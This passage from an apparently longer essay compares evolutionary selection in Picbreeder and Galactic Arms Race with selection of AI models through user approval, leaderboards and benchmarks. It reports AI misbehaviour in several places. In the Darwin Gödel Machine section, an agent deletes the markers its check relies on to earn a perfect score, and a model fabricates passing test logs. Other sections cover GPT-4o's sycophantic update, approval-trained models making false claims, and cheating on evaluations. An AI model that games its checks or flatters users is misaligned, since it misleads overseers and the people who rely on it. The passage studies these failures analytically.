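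Picbreeder's collection reflects many people's choices, but a few enthusiasts made a large share of them. By August 2010 the site had just over 500 registered users and over 7,500 published images, and one user had published more than 2,500 of those images. The ten most prolific users had published over half of the top-rated ones. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years.

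Some images had unlikely ancestors. An article published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, says that Stanley was using the site in 2007 when an image of an alien evolved into one of a race car, and that the experience "changed his life". Someone looking for a car would have had little reason to choose an alien as a parent. The Skull, one of the site's best-known images, evolved over 74 generations from ancestors that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

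### Trying to breed the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether an algorithm could find such images if they were its goal. They took six Picbreeder images as targets and kept the site's networks and mutations, but replaced the human user with a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target. They used a population of 150 instead of 15 and ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

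The function compared the grey values of the two images at 128 by 128 pixels, and also the changes in grey between neighbouring pixels. For each candidate value *c* and target value *t*, it calculated

difference = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

The error is the average of these differences, and fitness is 1 minus the square of the error. A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted anything above 0.75 as a success. They describe this threshold as an average error of 5.75%, but the formula as printed gives about 14% if the error is the same everywhere. If the threshold was looser than they stated, the failures would be more striking.

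| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Functions in original network | Functions in re-evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 9 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 25 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 23 | – |

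The fitness function could guide a small search. In a preliminary test, Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct network structure for the Simple image and let evolution adjust only the strengths of its five connections. Evolution succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

They explain the failures by looking at the ancestors of the Eye. For about the first seven generations, the person who bred it chose images that looked nothing like an eye. A function that rewards resemblance to the finished image would have rejected them. In the one successful run, the algorithm passed through images that already resembled the Eye and improved them piece by piece. Each improvement tended to add a little structure, which also explains why the re-evolved networks were so large.

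Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made matters worse, because it would penalise the useful ancestors more heavily. That is plausible for the Eye, but they tested only one measure. A function that rewarded a general feature such as symmetry might have preserved some of the ancestors.

The comparison of 74 generations with 30,000 also overstates Picbreeder's advantage. The 74 generations include only the choices that led to the Skull, one of thousands of different pictures that users produced, and Woolley and Stanley selected it as a target after it had appeared. Picbreeder's users had worked through more than 140,000 generations in all. At 15 images each, that is over two million images, roughly half the 4.5 million in one full run of the algorithm.

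For the same reason, the experiment does not show that people are better than algorithms at reaching a chosen target. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the Skull again from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a person, and that users who arrive with a particular picture in mind often find the site frustrating. They also cite experiments with novelty search, an automatic method that rewards behaviour unlike what has appeared before. It solved misleading mazes more often and more quickly than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal. Having no fixed target may therefore matter more than having a person choose the parents.

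*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the general claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful guidance it gives. The Avida experiments fit this pattern, since EQU evolved only where Lenski and colleagues also rewarded simpler functions that they knew were related to it. Picbreeder's users did not know which images would lead to the Skull, but they preserved its ancestors because they liked them for other reasons.

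### Galactic Arms Race and selection by use

Asking people to choose interrupts whatever else they are doing. *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game* (Hastings, Guha and Stanley, 2009) describes a game that bred weapons without asking players to rate anything. Players flew spaceships and fought enemies with weapons that sprayed particles. Networks like Picbreeder's controlled each particle's speed, direction and colour. All the evolved weapons fired the same number of particles with the same strength, so evolution could change only the pattern.

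A destroyed enemy base might leave behind a new weapon, with a small preview of how it fired. A player could carry three weapons and had to give one up to take another. A new weapon could become a parent only after someone had picked it up, and it left the population when its owner discarded it.

The game also kept a score for every weapon, between 1 and 1,000. Firing a weapon raised its score at a constant rate and lowered the scores of the player's other weapons at the same rate. When the game created a new weapon, it had an 80% chance of breeding it from an existing one, chosen with a probability proportional to its score. Otherwise, it was equally likely to use a collection that the developers had evolved beforehand or to generate a weapon at random.

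In about two months, 1,007 player accounts on the official server encountered 379,081 new weapons and picked up 35% of them. The designers had not foreseen some of the popular types, such as weapons that built a protective wall of particles in front of the ship. Players made only 1.5% of their kills with the plain weapons they started with. They could trade an evolved weapon for a plain one and some game money at any time, yet plain weapons made up only 4% of those held by players above level 50. This is good evidence that players preferred the evolved weapons, though it doesn't show which ones they valued most.

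The scoring rule shows how use and value can differ. Suppose firing adds one point per second to the weapon in use and subtracts one from each of the others. If a player uses a weapon for a share *u* of their firing time, its score changes on average by

*u* − (1 − *u*) = 2*u* − 1

points per second. The score rises only if the player uses the weapon for more than half of the time. If they divide their time equally among three weapons, all three tend to fall towards the minimum, apart from brief rises while each is in use. A defensive weapon that saves the ship but is needed for only a fifth of the firing time would also leave few offspring.

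Hastings and colleagues limited the maximum score and made unused weapons lose points, because some weapons need more shots than others and frequent players could have too much influence. They had no player ratings, so they had to infer which weapons players liked from which ones the players fired. They proposed a later study in which players would rate their weapons.

The game combined deliberate choice with selection by use. A player who took a weapon after seeing its preview chose it deliberately and gave up another weapon for it. Firing the weapon then affected how many offspring it left, even if the player didn't know that the game was breeding weapons. Players might fire a weapon because it looked good, because it worked against the nearest enemy or out of habit, and all these reasons counted the same toward its score. A Picbreeder user who selects an image, by contrast, intends to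 see more like it.

Hastings and colleagues call the players' preferences implicit because players never stated them. But the weapons' fitness was imposed in the same sense as Avida's rewards. The designers decided that firing should count and by how much, the players' behaviour determined which weapons scored well, and the server made the copies.

### The limits of human selectors

Fatigue limits both the number of generations and the number of variants in each. Takagi explains that screen size restricts how many pictures a person can compare. Sounds and moving images are harder to compare, because the person must remember each one while judging the next. A person who sees 15 images per generation views 300 in 20 generations, whereas the algorithm in the Picbreeder experiment could evaluate 300 in two.

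One remedy is to let software do some of the judging. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) used a function that predicted the user's scores, so that people designing a tiny mechanical resonator had less to evaluate. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) used both automatic measures of beauty and the judgements of several people to search the pictures a trained image generator could produce. Such methods save effort, but they bring back the risk that evolution will exploit a proxy for what people want.

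Someone may also score the same picture differently an hour later, even if they are trying to be consistent. Takagi reports that in simulations that included the variation measured in people's scores, it had almost no effect on whether the search converged. He attributes this mainly to the loose goals of interactive evolution, where any result the person can't distinguish from the best one is good enough. Conflict between different people's tastes is a separate problem, which arose in the Living Image Project.

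A person can select only on what they perceive. Takagi notes that people normally judge a system's output, such as a filtered sound, and not the numbers that define the filter. When Picbreeder's Simple image was re-evolved, the successful copies looked much like the original, but their networks needed more than three times as many functions. Someone choosing by eye would have no reason to prefer the original's smaller network. Woolley and Stanley expect inefficient networks to obstruct later evolution, though they did not breed from the copies to test this. Picbreeder later added a viewer that displays an image's network, but users still choose parents from the pictures.

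### Breeders and product users

People who use a commercial product, or rate a chatbot's answers, also judge outputs without seeing how the system produces them. Like the players of Galactic Arms Race, they can influence later versions without intending to. If a company counts how often people use something, the heaviest users may also have disproportionate influence, unless the company limits how much their use counts, as Hastings and colleagues did.

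But a Picbreeder user sees 15 variants side by side, most of them closely related. Someone using a product usually sees one version and can compare it only with a rival product or their memory of an earlier version. They may know that an answer is satisfactory without knowing that another version would have given a better one. Even players of Galactic Arms Race had more to compare, since they carried three weapons and could preview others.

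A product's users also don't control which version is copied. On Picbreeder, a person's selection immediately determined the parents of the next generation. In Galactic Arms Race, a fixed rule converted players' firing of a weapon into its chance of reproducing. A company can decide how to interpret its users' behaviour, or ignore it, before choosing which version to keep and build on. Users' preferences then affect the outcome through the company's choice, and the company may want something different.

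Picbreeder preserved every published image, including unpopular ones, and most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated. A company that replaces a model version for all its customers does not let them continue with the old one. Its customers are more like the voters in the Living Image Project, because people with opposite preferences receive the same next generation.

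## Users as selectors, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The updated model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by appealing to the quirks of the people who judge a model's answers instead of improving the answers. OpenAI had used its customers' approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it.

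### What OpenAI changed

In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Most of the detail comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. Its staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one updated model. They first trained an existing base model on examples of ideal answers. They then applied reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked them. The model's final behaviour depended on which signals they chose and how they weighted them.

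The April update changed the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

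A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Training compares a candid answer with a flattering one. The primary signal rates the candid answer 0.2 higher, and user approval rates the flattering one 0.3 higher. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores higher as long as

0.2(1 − *w*) > 0.3*w*

which means *w* must be below 0.4. If three changes each add 0.15 to the weight of approval, starting from zero, any one or two of them leave the candid answer ahead. All three raise *w* to 0.45, and training begins to favour flattery.

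OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not disclose the weights or report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it remains uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions that tested mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. These offline evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the update.

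The doubts came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release process did not test for sycophancy.

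Managers therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and said it feels risky to rely on a qualitative judgement that contradicts them. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was part of the evidence for withdrawing the update, so users' reactions contributed to both its release and its withdrawal.

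### The same approval, used twice

The thumbs data changed the model during training, while the A/B test helped OpenAI decide which of two finished versions to run for everyone. Only the release decision was selection in the sense of changing how many copies of each variant exist. The two uses of user feedback also need different remedies. The update might have been less sycophantic without the new reward signal, but OpenAI would still have had no test for sycophancy. If it had had one, it could have rejected the update even though training had gone wrong.

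Using similar evidence at both stages makes the release test less informative. In the earlier example, where a score is true quality plus an equally variable error, a candidate that leads by 10 points on one test has an expected real advantage of 5 points. If a second test with an independent error also shows a 10-point lead, the expected advantage rises to 6.7. If the second test has the same error as the first, it stays at 5. Users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will probably reward it again in an A/B test.

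The two uses of approval did not overlap completely, since the A/B test also recorded preferences and usage, and the offline evaluations did not depend on users' ratings. But neither kind of test measured sycophancy in enough detail to reveal the problem. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned a trial phase in which users could volunteer to give direct feedback.

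These were plans, and only measuring later models could show how well they worked. The April version is a poor guide to the sycophancy of models in use in 2026, because OpenAI withdrew it within days and has since replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with several newer models.

### Training for the approval of simulated audiences

OpenAI's account cannot isolate the effect of approval, because the update changed so much else. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied that effect in a simpler setting. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over customers, voters and social-media users. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, simulated all of these audiences by playing 20 characters with different biographies.

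For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 real texts for training and another 1,024 for evaluation. The texts were descriptions of electronic products, biographies of political candidates, and news articles. The model wrote two messages about each text, such as two sales pitches for the same product. Each of the 20 characters commented on both messages and chose one, and the model then trained on the majority's choice. In a variant that El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

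El and Zou then matched each trained model against its untrained version before the simulated audience. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original texts for false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were as follows:

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
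| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article said at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common, though it is debatable whether populism in a campaign speech is a sign of misconduct.

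False claims increased in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen produced about four more misleading sales pitches among 1,024. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 28.9%, even though its posts became more popular. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the rise comes from Qwen trained without it.

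El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. The trained models again won more comparisons, but the side effects of training for approval depended on the audience. Populism and misleading sales pitches increased as before, while disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

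In one test, real people compared sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The gain in appeal carried over to humans, at least in sales. The test does not show that the false claims caused the gain, and El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalise fabrications. The simulated customers had little chance to do so, because they judged only the pitches and not the product descriptions they were based on.

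### Choosing a variant on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also use approval to choose among finished models, as OpenAI did with its A/B test. Chatbot Arena, a public website founded in 2023, lets anyone enter a question and vote on answers from two anonymous models. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, taking the strength of each opponent into account. On the Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of

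1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its contests, leaving ties aside. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 11 points to only 51.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

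Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are identical, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. If each score has a standard error *s*, the best of two identical variants will score about 0.56*s* too high on average, the best of 27 about 2*s*, and the best of 50 about 2.25*s*. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were roughly 21 points either way. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, *s* is about 11, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

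The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. They also put the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives the same 11 points if *s* is about five points, which is plausible with more votes. The two sides therefore disagree more about how long the advantage lasts and how many votes it rests on than about the statistics.

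Singh and colleagues had also simulated private testing, but the simulation is weak evidence of the size of the effect. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's operators objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. They also denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and they pointed to a testing policy published in March 2024. They planned to state this permission more explicitly and, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, to mark the winner's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes.

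New votes remove luck from the scores, but not real differences in appeal. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. A developer who publishes the better of two such versions may keep much of the advantage. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences.

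That is a fair defence if votes measure what the site's visitors want from a model. It is weaker if developers treat votes as a measure of general quality, because voters only choose which of two answers they prefer at the time. OpenAI's trial users also liked the April update. Private testing lets developers select for whatever voters reward, including flattery, though Singh and colleagues did not show that the variants developers picked were more sycophantic. They found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

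### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also try to save a model that its developer wants to retire. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), thousands of people protested online, and within five days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had also preferred GPT-4o for other reasons.

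Some protesters had built working routines around the model, while others treated it as a friend or partner. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied 1,482 posts from the first wave of protest. Clubic reports that posts describing the change as forced or imposed made twice as many claims about rights, consent and autonomy. Some of the anger was therefore about losing the choice, which could upset users with no special attachment to GPT-4o.

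OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. Business and educational customers could still use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports that the company gave low use as its reason, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. Clubic calculated that this could still mean 800,000 people.

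The campaigners disputed the figure's significance, because ChatGPT switched people to newer models by default and free users could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid for a subscription, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose GPT-4o. OpenAI, which controlled access to the model, cited its low use as a reason to retire it.

ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, described it as still active in October 2026. A petition to keep the model available had 23,930 signatures. In February, about 30 people had held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. Campaigners also began to ask OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, so that others could run it, but a petition for this had only 472 signatures. One coalition wanted the version from March 2025, which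 predates the sycophantic update, so wanting GPT-4o back did not necessarily mean wanting that update back.

Other companies could still use GPT-4o in their own software through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is ending too. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the last day for the oldest version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove the model from the interface on 14 January 2027, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives the same date.

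User attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months but did not prevent its retirement. OpenAI also faced pressure to retire the model from lawsuits by families, who alleged that it had manipulated users emotionally in long conversations. Several of the cases involved suicide. OpenAI did not give the lawsuits as its reason for retiring the model, so their influence is unclear.

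Some of the traits people liked in GPT-4o may outlast it. OpenAI said it had used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a friendly style and adjust the model's warmth. A developer can build a trait into a new model without copying the old one, whereas a digital organism's traits normally disappear with its lineage.

### What users controlled

OpenAI made every copy of GPT-4o that its customers used, and it could replace or withdraw them all. It also set the selection criterion by deciding how much a thumbs-up counted in training and how much an A/B test counted against an expert's doubts. Users supplied the judgements, as players did in Galactic Arms Race, and fitness was imposed in both cases.

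Flattery behaved like a correlated trait and increased along with approval, although nobody at OpenAI chose it as a goal. Users saw only their own conversations. OpenAI could see totals for many users, but could not tell from them whether users approved of good advice or of praise. The expert testers could examine the conversations themselves, but only a small number, and they had no agreed measure to support their impression.

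If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, as the campaigners ask, users could copy and run the model themselves. Users' attachment would then directly affect the number of copies, and a small group of devoted users could keep the model in use after OpenAI stopped offering it.

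## Developers as selectors, from benchmarks to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Developers use benchmarks as well as user approval to choose among models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A developer who has trained several candidates can run them all on the same benchmark and build the next version from the one that scores highest. People usually make this decision after weighing many results, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine, software makes it dozens of times in a row.

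*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

### One round of the machine

The system evolves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to solve programming tasks. The language model stays the same, and only the Python code around it changes. That code determines the model's instructions, its tools and how many attempts it makes. The first agent had only two tools, one to run commands and one to display files or replace their entire contents.

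An archive holds every working agent produced so far. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance depends on the share *α* of benchmark tasks it has solved and the number *n* of working children it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

The software divides each agent's weight by the sum of all the weights to get the agent's probability of becoming a parent. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the better agent is roughly ten times as likely to be chosen. Once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. The software excludes only agents with a perfect score.

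A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make this change to its own code, producing a child.

The child is tested on one of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks to show that it can still edit code, then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

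Finally, the software adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, about half the children met this condition, and the software discarded the rest.

### What the runs produced

Each run lasted 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions, using subsets of the benchmarks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
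|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agent on SWE-bench could view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. Its ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their parents, much as some Avida populations acquired harmful mutations on the way to EQU. A system that always bred from the top scorer would have passed over those two agents, at least for a while.

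These comparisons have some weaknesses. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000, so the full system also used more computation. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so the result was repeatable on that benchmark. The repeat runs did not cover SWE-bench or the reduced versions.

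The scores on small subsets were also somewhat inflated. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of its 50 tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent solved 14.0% and 14.2% respectively. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, and choosing the highest of many such scores favours lucky agents, as it does on Chatbot Arena. The best agent may also have been adapted to those particular tasks. Even so, it solved more than twice as many tasks as the first agent on the full benchmark.

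Some of the improvements carried over to other conditions. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, which it had never encountered. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. The best Polyglot agent's improvements carried over less well. It had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models, the agent's advantage over the first agent shrank to little more than one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 225.

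### A perfect score without the repair

The researchers also tried to use the system to correct a fault in its agents. When Claude's input became very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a command and its result, although no command had run. Sakana AI, which built the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* a log of invented tests that had all "passed". The log became part of the model's input, so the model later treated its untested code as tested.

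Zhang and colleagues wrote a new score to detect imitated tool calls. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding imitation. If there was no imitation at all, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

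In a run of 150 rounds, one agent reached the perfect average of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check could no longer detect the fault, which remained. Another agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67, so a real but incomplete repair scored lower than disabling the check.

This resembles the GenProg program that deleted the files containing the correct answers. GenProg's changes were undirected, however, whereas a language model wrote this one after reading an instruction that forbade it. The published code does not show whether the model meant to cheat. The code's comments describe a move from text markers to a "structured format", which could have been an attempt to tidy the log. The change would have earned the same score either way.

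Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents, and report that such exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible. The score registered only the markers, but the researchers discovered this exploit because the archive preserves every change to the code, so a person could read what the agent had done to the markers.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Software handles more of the process in later systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, lists two that followed the Darwin Gödel Machine. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents differently, judging each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

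The software adds up the tasks solved and failed across each clade, then picks a parent at random, favouring clades with a high success rate. If an agent solved 5 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 10 of 40, its clade has a success rate of 15/50, or 30%. If a second agent solved only 4 of 10 but its descendants solved 24 of 40, its clade's rate is 56%, so the second agent is more likely to be chosen as the parent. The rule rewards an agent for what its descendants achieve, which a single benchmark score can't measure.

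*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this rule and gave the agents better evidence for their modifications. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of one failure. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two lineages' attempts at the same task. With a small language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The first agent already solved half of the tasks, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 30.7% reported in 2025.

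Agents in the original system could not modify the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or the procedure for diagnosing failures and proposing improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure part of the agent's editable code. They tested the new system on several kinds of task, including predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. Median accuracy on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, while the original system remained at zero. Part of the early gain came from learning to answer in the required format. A version of the original system that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 71%.

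People still chose the tasks and the scoring in *Hyperagents*. They also fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, although a preliminary experiment let the system try to improve that rule too.

### Breeding, or something closer to an ecosystem?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In their breeder scenario, humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. They say the Darwin Gödel Machine is "edging closer" to the ecosystem scenario, and point out that its open-ended exploration improves its own coding ability as well as its benchmark results.

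The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that human designers set the benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents produce offspring. None of the agents reproduces by itself outside the experiment.

Boudry is right about the criterion, and his reply also covers the later systems, whose scores still come from tasks that people selected. But unlike the genomes in a genetic algorithm, the agents can produce their own modified offspring. Some may do this more reliably than others, and an agent whose modifications usually work will leave more descendants than an equally high-scoring agent whose modifications often break the code. This advantage is implicit, like that of efficient copying in Avida.

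The designers' formula weakens this advantage, because each working child reduces its parent's chance of being chosen again. Suppose an agent's modifications work with probability *q* and it already has *n* working children. Among agents with the same score, it gains working children at a rate proportional to *q* / (1 + *n*). If *n* is treated as continuous, (1 + *n*)² increases at a rate proportional to *q*, so over a long run *n* is roughly proportional to the square root of *q*. An agent whose modifications work twice as often therefore ends up with only about 1.4 times as many working children.

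Fitness in the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore mainly imposed, and even the implicit part operates under a rule that the researchers wrote. The system would be much more like an ecosystem if agents controlled the tests or kept running when nobody chose them. An agent's removal of the markers is the best evidence for Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's concern, because it changed the information available for selection. But this happened in an isolated test environment, and the researchers could still discard the agent.

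### When the benchmark is wrong

Commercial developers can consult more than a single score, but they still use benchmarks to compare models, so errors in a benchmark can affect which model they release and build upon. SWE-bench Verified illustrates the problem. Zhang and colleagues chose this version because people had filtered the original benchmark for solvable tasks.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* and the page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark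 no longer measured coding ability well.

Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct programs, while remembered answers raise scores without showing any skill. If the 82 tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the expected one, a model that programmed perfectly but had never seen the answers might score only about 84%. A model could then score higher by remembering the expected answers, and a developer choosing between two high scorers might pick the one that remembered more of them.

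These faults are less damaging to the Darwin Gödel Machine's results. All its agents on SWE-bench used the same language model, so memorised answers alone do not explain why some solved far more problems than others.

A model's capabilities are also hard to measure when it cheats during a test. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans if the model succeeds at it half of the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed greatly depending on how it counted cheating, and METR did not consider them robust.

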